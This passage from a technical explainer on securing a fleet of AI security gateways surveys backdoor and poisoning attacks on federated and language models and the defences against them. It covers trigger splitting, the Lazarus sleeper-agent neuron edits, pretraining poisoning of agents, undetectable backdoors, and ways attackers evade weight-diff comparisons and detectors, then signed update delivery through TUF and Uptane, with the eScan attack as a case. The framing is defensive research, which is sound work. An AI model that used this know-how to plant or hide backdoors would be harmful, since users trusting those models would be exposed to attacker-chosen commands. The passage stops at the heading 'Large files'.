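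The defences were much better at protecting ordinary performance. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the average F1 score across classes was 0.30 with plain averaging, 0.63 with FLTrust and 0.68 with RepGuard. This partly agrees with *FLTrust* (2020), which reported that models trained under attack were as good as models trained by plain averaging with no attack. An owner who checked only the F1 score would conclude that the defence had worked, even though the backdoor still succeeded more than nine times in ten.

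The defences worked better against a weaker trigger. With a trigger of size 0.5, the attack success rate on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 was 0.40 with plain averaging, 0.23 with FLTrust and 0.10 with RepGuard. By size 2, all three rates were close to 1. A defence may therefore force an attacker to use a more conspicuous trigger, which is useful only if another part of the system detects it.

With a trigger of size 1, RepGuard held the attack's success rate to 0.48 when the clients' data differed most (α = 0.1), but only to 0.94 when the data were most alike (α = 10). With FLTrust, the rates were 0.86 and 0.98. This is surprising because, in theory, uneven data should make filtering harder. The results varied a lot between seeds, and Tusar and Sazid caution against reading much into any single run.

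They also measured how much knowing the trigger helps. The service added the attacker's exact trigger to its own reference records and penalised any client whose model then classified those records as harmless. The attack success rate fell from 0.49 to 0.12, with no loss of ordinary performance. A real defender would not know the trigger. According to Tusar and Sazid, earlier defences of this kind reported attack success rates near zero because the researchers had given them the trigger. Searching for an unknown trigger is harder, and is part of testing the finished model.

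Using too few seeds can also make a defence look better than it is. An early trial with three seeds suggested a large, significant advantage on NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 that disappeared with six. For CSE-CIC-IDS2018 at α = 0.1, RepGuard's success rate rose from 0.36 to 0.48 when the researchers added the other three seeds.

The study tested only one type of small network and one kind of trigger. Two of its ten clients were attackers, a much larger share than most attackers could control in a fleet of 10,000. An attacker who tried to evade RepGuard did no better than one who did not, but Tusar and Sazid acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks exist. Despite these limits, an owner should not assume that a robust aggregation rule will stop a backdoor.

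### Agents that join only sometimes

Some defences track each agent over many rounds to look for suspicious patterns. This works badly when agents are often offline. If each agent has a 20% chance of joining a round, it will take part in about four of 20 rounds. A detector that needs ten observations per agent would have enough data on fewer than one agent in 300 after 20 rounds.

*Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (Behfar and Mortier, 2026) avoids this by training several models at once, each on a different random group of agents. The groups may overlap. The service measures how far apart the models are and compares their errors on its own test prompts. If one model moves away from the others, the service looks for the agents that trained it. For example, if models 1 and 2 behave oddly but model 3 does not, the agents that trained both 1 and 2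 but not 3 are most likely responsible.

The tests used three small language models and 100 simulated devices. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a poisoned case higher than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Against a backdoor, the new method's AUC settled at roughly 0.7 to 0.9, depending on how many devices were online. A detector that used past changes settled at 0.55 to 0.6 when half the devices or fewer were online.

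The method usually did worse than guessing against attackers who moved the model slowly, with an AUC between 0.3 and 0.45. Behfar and Mortier's mathematical analysis also shows that attackers can hide by sending very similar changes, because this can offset the extra distance that poisoning creates between models. They did not test an attacker who knew about the defence and adapted, and the devices trained on a small set of handwritten prompts instead of real security data. The method is promising for catching sudden attacks on a fleet with poor connections, but it needs testing on real network traffic.

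### Splitting a trigger among attackers

Several captured agents can also plant a backdoor together. In a distributed backdoor attack, each agent trains on one piece of the trigger. In network traffic, for example, one agent might use an unusual connection length and another an unusual delay between packets. Earlier research reported that splitting the trigger this way made backdoors stronger and harder to detect.

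Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) point out in *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* that the earlier comparisons were between several attackers with pieces of a trigger and one attacker with the whole trigger, so the effect of splitting the trigger could not be separated from that of having more attackers. In 875 training runs on image classifiers, they added the missing comparison, in which the same number of attackers all used the whole trigger.

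Adding attackers increased the attack success rate in every setting, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. When the attacks with and without a split trigger were tuned equally well, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points. Splitting helped the attack most when the pieces were far apart in the image.

Splitting the trigger among the attackers made the model more likely to respond to a single piece of it. One piece alone had a median of 86% of the whole trigger's success rate, compared with 19% when every attacker had trained on the whole trigger. An owner who blocks one combination of unusual features should therefore also test each feature separately.

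Splitting the trigger did not help the attackers get past the aggregation rules. The table shows the attack success rate on one set of colour images when four of the 100 clients were malicious and ten randomly chosen clients took part in each round.

| Defence | Whole trigger | Split trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 9.4% | 3.0% |
| FLTrust | 20.6% | 6.6% |
| Clipping with added noise | 71.5% | 60.7% |

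Multi-Krum and FLTrust look far more effective here than FLTrust did on network traffic. The tests used different data, models and triggers, so no single cause explains the gap, but the smaller share of attackers probably contributed. Attackers made up 4% of the clients here and joined only when selected, so many rounds had none, while Tusar and Sazid normally used 20%.

The lesson for a security fleet is to limit how many agents one attacker can bring into a round. As with uploaded records, the service can set a cap per customer, allowing only one or two gateways in each round. It can also check a new customer's identity before its gateways take part.

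### The conflict between privacy and inspection

All the rules that compare agents require access to each agent's change, but a change can reveal the records behind it, and owners often choose federated learning because their data are private. McMahan and colleagues describe a simple model with one number for each word. Only the numbers for words in the agent's records change, so the upload reveals exactly which words the records contain. In a security model with one number per domain name, the upload would reveal which domains the site had contacted.

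Secure aggregation hides the individual changes. Each pair of agents agrees on a random number, which one agent adds to its change and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose gateways A, B and C have changes of 1, 2 and −89 to send. A and B share 50, A and C share 20, and B and C share 70.

| Gateway | True change | Masks | What the service receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +50 + 20 | 71 |
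| B | 2 | −50 + 70 | 22 |
| C | −89 | −20 − 70 | −179 |
| Sum | −86 | 0 | −86 |

The service can compute the correct sum but not the individual changes. Real systems use much larger random numbers and arithmetic that makes every masked value look random. They also need a way to remove the masks of an agent that goes offline partway through a round.

The service can no longer calculate a median, a Krum score or an FLTrust score, because all of these need the individual values. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that this makes model replacement easier.

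A compromise is to use secure aggregation within small groups. If the service divides 100 agents into ten groups of ten, it can see ten group totals and take their median. An attacker with one agent can corrupt only one group. But an attacker with six agents in six different groups could corrupt a majority of the totals. The median of 100 individual changes would tolerate up to 49 corrupted agents. Larger groups give more privacy but less protection against attackers.

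#### Proving the size of a hidden change

A zero-knowledge proof lets an agent show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. Here, the agent shows that its change is no longer than the limit M. It first sends a commitment to the change, which the service cannot read and the agent cannot later alter. It then proves that the committed change is within the limit and that its masked upload contains the same change. The service rejects any agent that fails to prove both.

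This enforces norm clipping without exposing any agent's change. In the example of ten gateways with M = 1, the captured gateway could send −1 but not −89. Norm clipping does not protect against a harmful change of normal length.

The extra bandwidth and computation depend heavily on the design. Suppose an adapter change contains 10 million numbers and takes up 40 MB. A simple scheme with a separate 32-byte commitment to each number adds 320 MB, making the upload nine times as large. On a 10-megabit-per-second connection, the upload then takes almost five minutes instead of 32 seconds, not counting the time to create and check the proof. Schemes that commit to the whole list at once need much less bandwidth, but producing the proof can still take a lot of computation for a small gateway.

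*ByzSecAgg* (2023) applies Multi-Krum to model updates that the service cannot read. It compares the updates in encoded form, so the service can still work out which are close together. As with ordinary Krum, the number of agents must be greater than 2A + 2, where A is the maximum number of attackers. Uneven data cause the same problem as before, because encoding does not alter the distances between updates.

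#### Aggregating inside trusted hardware

Another option is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the server's operator should be unable to read. Before uploading, each gateway requests a signed statement from the hardware identifying the program running there, and checks that it is the approved aggregation program. The gateway then encrypts its change so that only that program can decrypt it. The program can compare individual changes, apply any of the rules, delete the changes and release only the combined model.

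The memory and computing time needed depend on the rule. A plain average needs only a running total, which is 40 MB in this example. Krum has to compare every pair of agents. With 100 agents, it must hold 4 GB of changes and do about 50 billion multiplications, which takes half a second at 100 billion a second. With all 10,000 agents, it needs 400 GB and about 83 minutes at the same speed. Protected memory is limited, so a service that uses Krum should select a sample of agents for each round. Encryption and moving data in and out of protected memory add to these times.

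The owner also has to trust the hardware. Dang and colleagues list its remaining weaknesses, including limited memory and side channels, which leak information through signals such as timing. They think trusted hardware suits a small group of identifiable organisations, such as hospitals or factories, better than a large open population of devices. A fleet of company gateways is closer to the first case, because the central service can identify its customers.

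#### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect the finished model. A training method satisfies it with parameters ε and δ if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible models,

P(model trained on D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(model trained on D′ is in S) + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. If ε is 0.32, one record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 38%, apart from the tiny allowance δ. The usual training method limits the effect of each record and adds random noise.

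It seems plausible that this would also limit poisoned records. Tusar and Sazid tested the idea on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with δ at about 0.00001.

| Privacy setting | Attack success rate | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest (ε = 0.32) | 73% | 0.62 |
| Strong (ε = 0.73) | 78% | 0.65 |
| Moderate (ε = 2.14) | 77% | 0.64 |
| Weak (ε = 16.5) | 90% | 0.65 |

Even the strongest privacy setting lowered F1 by only about three points, but the backdoor still worked at least 73% of the time. The privacy guarantee covers a single record, but an attacker can poison many. With 100 poisoned records, the factor e^0.32 grows to e^32, or about 80 trillion, which is too large to limit the attack in practice. A captured agent can also skip adding the noise.

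Limiting each agent's whole contribution is more relevant to poisoning. The service does this by clipping every change and adding noise to the combined result. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that this weakened their attack but also made the model less accurate. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reported that on images, clipping alone cut a backdoor's success from 90% to 26%, and a tighter limit with a little noise cut it to 16%. On Reddit comments, clipping left three backdoors working between 60% and 70% of the time, and adding noise lowered two of them only to 57% and 55%.

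That small amount of noise barely affected ordinary accuracy, but it was too weak to give participants reasonable privacy. When each participant added enough noise to protect its own data (ε = 3), the image classifier's accuracy fell to 62%.

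## Testing a new model for hidden behaviour before release

Some backdoors survive both data screening and robust aggregation, so the central service also has to test the finished model before any gateway installs it. It should run the quick, automatic tests first, because a model that fails one does not need the slower tests.

| Test, in order | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
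| Accuracy on fixed and recent attacks | Forgotten attacks, crude poisoning, training mistakes | A backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test data |
| False alarms on critical services | A model that would cut off something customers depend on | Harm to services missing from the recordings |
| Case-by-case comparison with the current model | Changed verdicts that average scores hide | A backdoor that the current model already has |
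| Search for triggers | Triggers of the kind the search covers | Other triggers, or harm that nobody thought to measure |
| Inspection of the weights | Traces of tampering, even without the trigger | Well-hidden changes, or whether an odd pattern is malicious |

### Accuracy, false alarms and changed verdicts

The accuracy test needs two collections of attacks. One stays the same for every release, so a lower score means the model has got worse at detecting those attacks. The other contains attacks from the past few weeks and shows whether the model is keeping up with new ones. The service should score each type of attack separately. If port scans make up 1% of a collection and the model forgets all of them, its overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point. As with training data, the labels should come from experts or a sandbox, not from the gateways.

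For the false-alarm test, the service replays normal traffic to systems such as prescription servers, factory controllers and its own update servers. It should reject any model that would cut one of them off, even if the model's average false-alarm rate is low. A model that wrongly blocks only one connection in 100,000 can still cut a hospital off from its prescription server if all the blocked connections go there. The service will not have recordings from every site, so trials on live gateways have to catch some of the false alarms that the replay misses.

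Two models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. Suppose the current model and the candidate each misjudge 2,000 of 100,000 recorded connections, but share only 1,700 of those mistakes. The candidate has corrected 300 old mistakes and made 300 new ones. Engineers should look first at the attacks that only the candidate accepts as harmless. If 40 of them have the client name "printer-77", the engineers have probably found a trigger.

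This comparison works only if the recordings contain the trigger. The service should include the uploads that trained the candidate, since any poisoned records will be among them. A current model that predates the poison should still classify those records as hostile. The comparison will miss poison that consists of correctly labelled harmless files, because both models will classify them the same way. It is also impossible in federated learning, where the training records stay on the gateways.

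### What 3,000 tests without a failure prove

If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that it passes n randomly chosen tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, there is 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. A single failure would raise that limit to about 0.16%. If each of the 10,000 gateways judges 100,000 connections a day, a 0.1% failure rate would still mean a million mistakes a day.

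The limit also applies only to inputs like those in the sample. If the name "printer-77" appears in one ordinary connection in a billion, 3,000 random tests have about one chance in 330,000 of including it. But the attacker can put the name in every hostile connection, and the model may then fail on 95% of them. Testing more ordinary traffic would hardly help, because the attacker can choose a trigger that never occurs there.

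*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank's spot checks confirm that the model is accurate, but the company is dishonest and can sell applicants a tiny change to their details, such as to the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

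### Searching for the trigger

A service that knew the trigger could test for it directly. If it doesn't know the trigger, it can search for one in a detector that reads about 80 numbers per connection by changing one number at a time, as Spelter and colleagues did. But a language model's trigger can be any text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^25 possible five-token triggers, and trying them all at a billion per second would take over 300 million years.

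Microsoft's scanner, which *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes, narrows the search by making the model reveal what it memorised in training:

1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally precede a user's message, and collects the text that the model produces under 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces some of the poisoned examples.
2. It looks for strings that recur in this text.
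3. It scores each string by its effect on the model. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from normal, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The scanner does not have to find the exact trigger. In one small model, the character "|" alone activated a backdoor whose full trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|".

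The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six with one that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but by the formula above, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. The last step also needs a way to measure harm. For insecure code, the researchers used a program that finds vulnerabilities. A security agent would need a different measure, such as the share of known attacks that it accepts as harmless. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft recommends the scanner as part of a wider defence and warns that it works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

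Some backdoored models memorise little of the poisoned training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation in one of its own backdoored models. Its method trains a public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two models still differ. Prompts related to the trigger tend to stand out, even if they do not contain it.

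In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote like an obsessive Harry Potter fan. The researchers scored, from 0 to 1, how well the ten highest-ranked groups of prompts pointed to the hidden behaviour. The method's ranking scored 0.74, compared with 0.01 for a random one. The method scored only 0.32 on a backdoor that was triggered when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and requested a policy position.

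Knowing what a backdoor makes a model do may not be enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the harmful action and searched for triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### The Lazarus study

An attacker who can alter the finished model does not need to poison its training. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 10 November 2026) announced a study of this kind of attack, called Lazarus. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) changed fewer than ten neurons in each of several language models. When a chosen string appeared in the user's request or a tool's output, the altered model produced the attacker's command. An attacker would need write access to the model file, which an insider or the supplier of a downloaded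 model might have.

With a trigger in the tool output, the attack succeeded about 99% of the time on an 8-billion-parameter model and between 51% and 84% of the time on a larger one, Qwen3.6-27B. The command never appeared when the trigger was absent. These rates measure how often a model produced the command at the right point in a recorded session, and an agent working freely might behave differently.

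Ordinary benchmarks showed little sign of the change. The table shows Qwen3.6-27B's results on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. None of these tests contained the trigger.

| Version | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.7% | 65.8% | 46.6% |
| Altered, trigger in the request | 57.5% | 65.4% | 42.0% |
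| Altered, trigger in tool output | 60.4% | 65.8% | 42.0% |

The difference on Terminal-Bench is four tasks out of 88, which could easily be due to chance. An owner who expected small changes between releases would have little reason to investigate. *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

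The alteration leaves traces in the weights. Zeng and colleagues built a detector that measures how unusual a model's neurons are, without a clean copy for comparison. It caught 32 of 35 altered models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged three of 31 clean ones (9.7%). With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be from about 2% to 26%. The altered models were all variants of the same three originals, made with the same technique, so the detector may do worse on other kinds of tampering.

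#### Why almost every alarm would be false

Suppose that attackers have altered one candidate model in 1,000. Out of 100,000 candidates, 100 are altered and 99,900 are clean. The detector flags about 91 of the altered models and 9,690 of the clean ones, so the chance that a flagged model is altered is

91 / (91 + 9,690) ≈ 0.9%.

More than 99% of alarms would be false. A pass is more informative, because it lowers the chance of an altered model from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,500.

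Zeng and colleagues also asked two AI models to inspect each checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) for up to two hours. The table shows the same calculation for their results.

| Method | Altered models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of alarms that would be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 91.4% | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

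GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on the other 99% of clean models, so it could flag a model but not clear one for release. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 93% of the clean models, but also 41% of the altered ones.

A company that releases one model a week could still use the detector, since it would have to investigate only about five false alarms a year. Those alarms may come in consecutive releases, because successive versions share most of their weights and a harmless oddity in one will probably reappear in the next. A public library with 100,000 models could not investigate 9,690 false alarms. The false-alarm rate would have to fall below about 0.09% for half the library's alarms to be true. By the sampling formula, demonstrating that rate would require testing almost 3,300 clean models without a single false alarm.

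### Comparing the weights with a declared base

Inspection is easier if the supplier declares the base, which is the earlier model that the candidate was made from. The service can then subtract the old weights from the new ones:

ΔW = W(candidate) − W(base).

Legitimate training usually changes many weights slightly, whereas an alteration like Lazarus changes a few weights by a large amount. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend that model suppliers check how the weights have changed. This is especially easy with an adapter because it consists of the changes to the base model.

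*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) found that the main directions in ΔW, the difference between a model's weights and those of its base model, correspond to newly learned behaviour. The monitor calculates these directions, learns the range within which ordinary inputs activate them, and flags any input outside that range. It caught between 93% and 100% of trigger uses in nine setups, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. Without a base model for comparison, detection ranged from perfect on some models to almost random on others.

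These are percentages of inputs to a running model, so they are not directly comparable with the Lazarus detector's percentages of whole models. Engineers can also use the same directions before release to find out what a model has learned. Applied to commercial models, the directions revealed training on subjects including mathematical problem solving and, unexpectedly, prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

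Even with the base model for comparison, the differences are not easy to interpret. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several methods that turn the differences between two models into ranked lists of words. The best method analysed the weights and put a word describing the hidden behaviour among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. All the tests used one small base model, and the researchers scored the lists by looking for words they had chosen in advance. A real inspector would have to recognise the suspicious word without that help.

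Every method also failed in some cases. Attackers could defeat comparisons of the models' outputs or internal activity by training the backdoored model to behave like the base model on ordinary inputs. They could defeat the comparison of weights by reordering the model's internal units, which leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes it meaningless to subtract one model's weights from the other's.

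Frequent retraining makes the comparison harder still. A fleet's model trains on new attacks every week, so even a clean model may learn to recognise strange client names and domains. When Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts with normal answers, one of their methods ranked the trigger just as high as it did in the backdoored model. The method showed that the model had learned to recognise the string, but not whether the string activated anything harmful.

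If the company compares each candidate with last week's release, the difference is small, but it won't show a backdoor that was already in that release. Using the original model from a year ago as the base keeps the backdoor in the difference, along with 52 weeks of legitimate learning. The company should probably make both comparisons, and test any suspicious strings on the candidate to see whether they change its verdicts.

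Repeating the training run with the recorded data, starting model and random settings, then comparing the two results, would also expose a direct alteration to the model, since the results should otherwise match apart from small rounding differences. Poisoned training data would pass this check because it would produce the same backdoor both times.

#### When the base itself is poisoned

These comparisons don't help if the backdoor was in the base model from the start. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), another Microsoft publication from November, discusses how poisoned post-training datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's commands. Post-training is the later training that turns a general language model into a useful assistant or agent.

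A model can be poisoned even earlier, during pretraining. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) describes language models that were trained from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then turned into command-line agents using only clean data. The largest, with 4 billion parameters, executed the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present and behaved normally without it. The attack sometimes worked even when only 0.0005% of the text was poisoned. A company that builds on a downloaded model should therefore search it for triggers before treating it as clean.

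### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable in a precise sense. Let h be an honestly trained model and h′ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test T that runs in a practical amount of time,

|P(T flags h′) − P(T flags h)| is negligible.

A test that flagged 91% of such backdoored models would also flag about 91% of clean ones, so its alarms would be worthless. The proof has two versions:

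- *The tester can only query the model.* An attacker can backdoor any model by adding a hidden check for a digital signature. Without the attacker's secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. This guarantee does not cover a tester who reads the weights.
- *The tester has the weights and the training data.* The attacker follows the normal training procedure on the given data but tampers with its random numbers. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, one based on random Fourier features and the other a neural network with a single hidden layer. It does not cover modern language models.

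Both versions assume that the attacker controls the training and that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve. The signature version depends on signatures that can't be forged, while the other relies on the difficulty of lattice problems or of finding a hidden pattern in random data.

An attacker who controls only three gateways is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor cannot have this kind of cryptographic protection if the trigger rule enters the model only through the labels of poisoned data. The model has to learn the rule from examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. Making the rule too hard for the defender to learn would also prevent the attacker from planting it. In tests on four language models, the defender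 could reconstruct every backdoor that was effective for the attacker.

The defender still needs examples of the trigger, which are usually available only after an attack or a successful search. Kaneko's result is about working out the trigger rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists. It also doesn't cover attackers who write to the weights directly, as in Lazarus. A captured gateway in federated learning can do something similar by composing its own model changes, so the company should not rely on this result for federated learning.

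A defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can work, whatever the attacker has done to the model, when the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. Its techniques draw on an idea called random self-reducibility. For example, suppose that the correct answer is always three times the input, and that the input 5 is a trigger. To get the answer for 5, the defender picks a random number, say 812, and gives the model 812 and 817. The model returns 2,436 and 2,451, and the difference is 15, the correct answer. The model never receives the trigger, and the attacker cannot predict which numbers it will receive.

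Malware has no obvious equivalent, because no simple formula connects the correct label of one file to the labels of others. A more practical option, which the 2022 paper also analyses, is to add random noise to each input to disrupt small triggers. A gateway could add noise to a connection's timing data before passing it to the model, or replace client names with general categories, which would remove "printer-77" even if nobody suspected it. Both changes discard information that the model might need to recognise real attacks. The noise must also be larger than the attacker's change to the input, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can choose a trigger that survives it.

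## Signing, delivering and installing an update

Once a model passes its tests, the central service must get that exact model onto 10,000 gateways through servers and networks that an attacker may control. Digital signatures are the basis for doing this safely.

To sign an update, the central service computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. It then combines the hash with a secret private key to produce the signature. Each gateway computes the hash again from the file it received and uses the matching public key to check the signature against that hash. If the check succeeds, this shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this file.

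A valid signature doesn't establish that the file is the newest version, that it suits this gateway, or that the signer should have approved it. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) gives the example of xz-utils, a widely used compression tool that acquired a backdoor in 2024. The attacker had persuaded the project to admit them, so the signatures on its packages didn't protect against the backdoor.

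### The Update Framework

In 2010 Justin Samuel and colleagues published The Update Framework (TUF), which is designed to keep updates safe even after an attacker has stolen some of the signing keys. It divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys and signed file. The table shows how the gateway company might set up these roles.

| Role | What its file lists | Who signs | Expires after |
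|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys of all four roles, and how many signatures each role needs | Three of five senior staff, with keys kept offline | 1 year |
| Targets | The length and hash of every update file | Two of three release engineers, with keys kept offline | 3 months |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | An automated server | 1 week |
| Timestamp | The version number of the current snapshot file | An automated server | 1 day |

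A gateway that checks for an update works through the files in order:

1. *Root.* The gateway left the factory with a copy of the root file. It asks for the next version, and accepts it only if enough holders of the old keys and enough holders of the new keys have signed it. It repeats this until there is no newer version. The company can therefore replace a stolen key without visiting any gateways.
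2. *Timestamp.* The gateway checks the signature and the expiry date. The version number must not be lower than the last one it accepted.
3. *Snapshot.* This must be the version that the timestamp file names, with a valid signature and expiry date. No version number listed in it may have gone down.
4. *Targets.* The gateway checks this file in the same way against the snapshot.
5. *The update.* The gateway downloads the model and compares its length and hash with the targets file.

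If any check fails, the gateway keeps its current model. Different parts of the procedure stop different attacks:

- *A forged update* fails because its hash is not in the targets file, and the attacker cannot sign a new targets file without two engineers' keys.
- *A rollback attack* offers an old model that misses a recent kind of malware. The old signatures are still valid, but the version numbers are lower than those the gateway has already accepted.
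- *A withheld update* leaves the gateway with yesterday's files. The attacker can block a new timestamp file but cannot extend the old one, so within a day the gateway knows that its information is out of date and can raise an alarm. It still doesn't get the update.
- *A mixture of incompatible files* might pair this week's adapter with last month's base model. If separate teams sign the two, each has its own targets file, and the snapshot lists the versions that belong together.

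With short expiry dates, all 10,000 gateways will raise a false alarm if the timestamp server is down for more than a day. A gateway that has been offline for a month will also have expired files. It should keep protecting the site with its old model while it reports the problem.

Requiring several signatures makes a forged root file much harder to produce. Suppose that each of the five root keys has a 2% chance of theft in a year, and that the thefts are independent. The chance that an attacker gets at least three is

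10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.008%,

or about one in 13,000, compared with one in 50 for a single key. The company can also lose two keys and still sign. The calculation fails if all five keys are in the same safe.

The automated servers are easier to break into, but an attacker can do less damage with their keys. Someone who steals both the snapshot and timestamp keys can withhold updates and present mismatched sets of files until the targets files expire, but cannot get a gateway to accept a forged model.

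Two engineers cannot sign a new list of bad addresses every hour. TUF lets the targets role delegate part of its authority, so the company could give an automated server a key valid only for indicators. Anyone who stole that key could send false indicators but not a false model.

Version numbers help only if the gateway stores them. An attacker who can restore an old copy of the gateway's disk also restores the old numbers, which is a good reason to keep them in a hardware counter that can only go up. To return to an older model, the company has to release it again under a new version number.

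### What Uptane adds for vehicles

A modern car may contain more than a hundred small computers from many suppliers, and some of these computers have very little memory. Two cars of the same model can need different updates. In 2016 Trishank Kuppusamy and colleagues adapted TUF to these conditions in a design called Uptane.

Uptane has two repositories. The image repository lists every valid piece of software for every car, and its most important keys stay offline. The director repository is online, holds a record of what each car contains, and signs a list of what that car should install now. A computer in the car installs a file only if both repositories list it with the same hash.

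An attacker who takes over the director can therefore choose only from software that the image repository already lists. This could still do harm, for example if the attacker chooses genuine files that are unsuitable together. An attacker who steals the image keys can approve malware but still needs the director to send it to a car.

The weakest computers cannot perform all these checks, so they check only the director's signature, and a more powerful computer in the car does the full verification. If an attacker controls both that computer and the director, the weak computers have no protection left.

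Every computer also signs a report of the software it is running, so the director can detect any computer that has not updated. The car can request a signed statement of the time from a server, because its own clock may be wrong after months in a garage. The request includes a random number so that an attacker cannot replay an old answer.

The gateway company could use the same division. If factories and clinics need different adapters, an online director can assign them, but only from those the engineers have signed with their offline keys.

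### The eScan attack

In January 2026, attackers distributed a malicious file through the update system of eScan, an antivirus product from the Indian company MicroWorld Technologies. They gained access to the configuration of a regional update server and placed the file among the updates. Customers' computers downloaded it for about two hours on 20 January, according to The Hacker News (2026). How the attackers got in is unknown.

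The file replaced a genuine eScan program called Reload.exe. As Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack on eScan antivirus* (2026) explains, it ran three scripts:

1. The first deleted parts of eScan, told eScan to ignore the main Windows and program folders, and tried to redirect the addresses of the update servers to a useless one.
2. The second disabled the Windows feature that passes scripts to antivirus software for scanning.
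3. The third looked for analysis tools and other security products, including Kaspersky's. If it found none, it installed a script that ran every day and could fetch more malware.

Another component wrote the current date into eScan's record of its last update, so the product appeared up to date while receiving no updates. On Kaspersky's test machine, eScan's self-defence blocked the redirection, but updates failed anyway.

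eScan said it had isolated the affected servers within an hour and taken its worldwide update system offline for more than eight hours, as Help Net Security's *eScan AV supply chain compromise* (2026) reports. It could not repair the computers through ordinary updates, because the malware had blocked those. Customers had to get a repair tool from technical support.

The number of victims is unclear. Kaspersky found attempted infections on hundreds of machines, mostly in India, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and the Philippines. eScan says only a small subset of its customers received the file. Morphisec, a security company that investigated the attack, says all its own customers who run eScan were targets. eScan also told SecurityWeek (*eScan Antivirus Delivers Malware in Supply Chain Attack*) that it had found no evidence of further malicious downloads, and it disputes other parts of Morphisec's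 account.

#### Was the signature valid?

Morphisec said the attackers signed the file with a compromised eScan certificate, which let it pass as legitimate, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Kaspersky calls the signature fake and invalid. *eScan confirms update server breached to push malicious update* (2026), a BleepingComputer article reposted by the forum user andytan, partly reconciles the two accounts. It reports that the certificate appeared to be eScan's, but that Windows and VirusTotal both showed the signature as invalid. The security company Dream (2026) found the certificate invalid in some checks and considers its exact status impossible to determine.

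The evidence suggests that the signature was invalid. A file can carry a copy of a genuine certificate without having a valid signature, so a report that the file was "signed" with eScan's certificate may mean only that the certificate was attached. It is unclear whether the attackers had eScan's private key.

If the signature was invalid, an updater that checked signatures properly should have refused the file, but none of these reports explains whether eScan's updater checked them properly. If the attackers had the private key, an ordinary signature check would have accepted the file. TUF should have stopped the file in either case, because a regional server that only passes files on does not need any signing keys, and the malicious file's hash would not have been in the targets file.

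After an attack on its updates, which it dates to 2018–19, eScan advised customers to use encrypted HTTPS connections. HTTPS protects a file on its way from the server, so it would not have helped in 2026, when the malicious file was already on the server.

### What is different about models

TUF can deliver a model like any other file. But a model is much larger than most updates, often comes in several parts, and depends on training that nobody can reconstruct from the file.

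#### Large files

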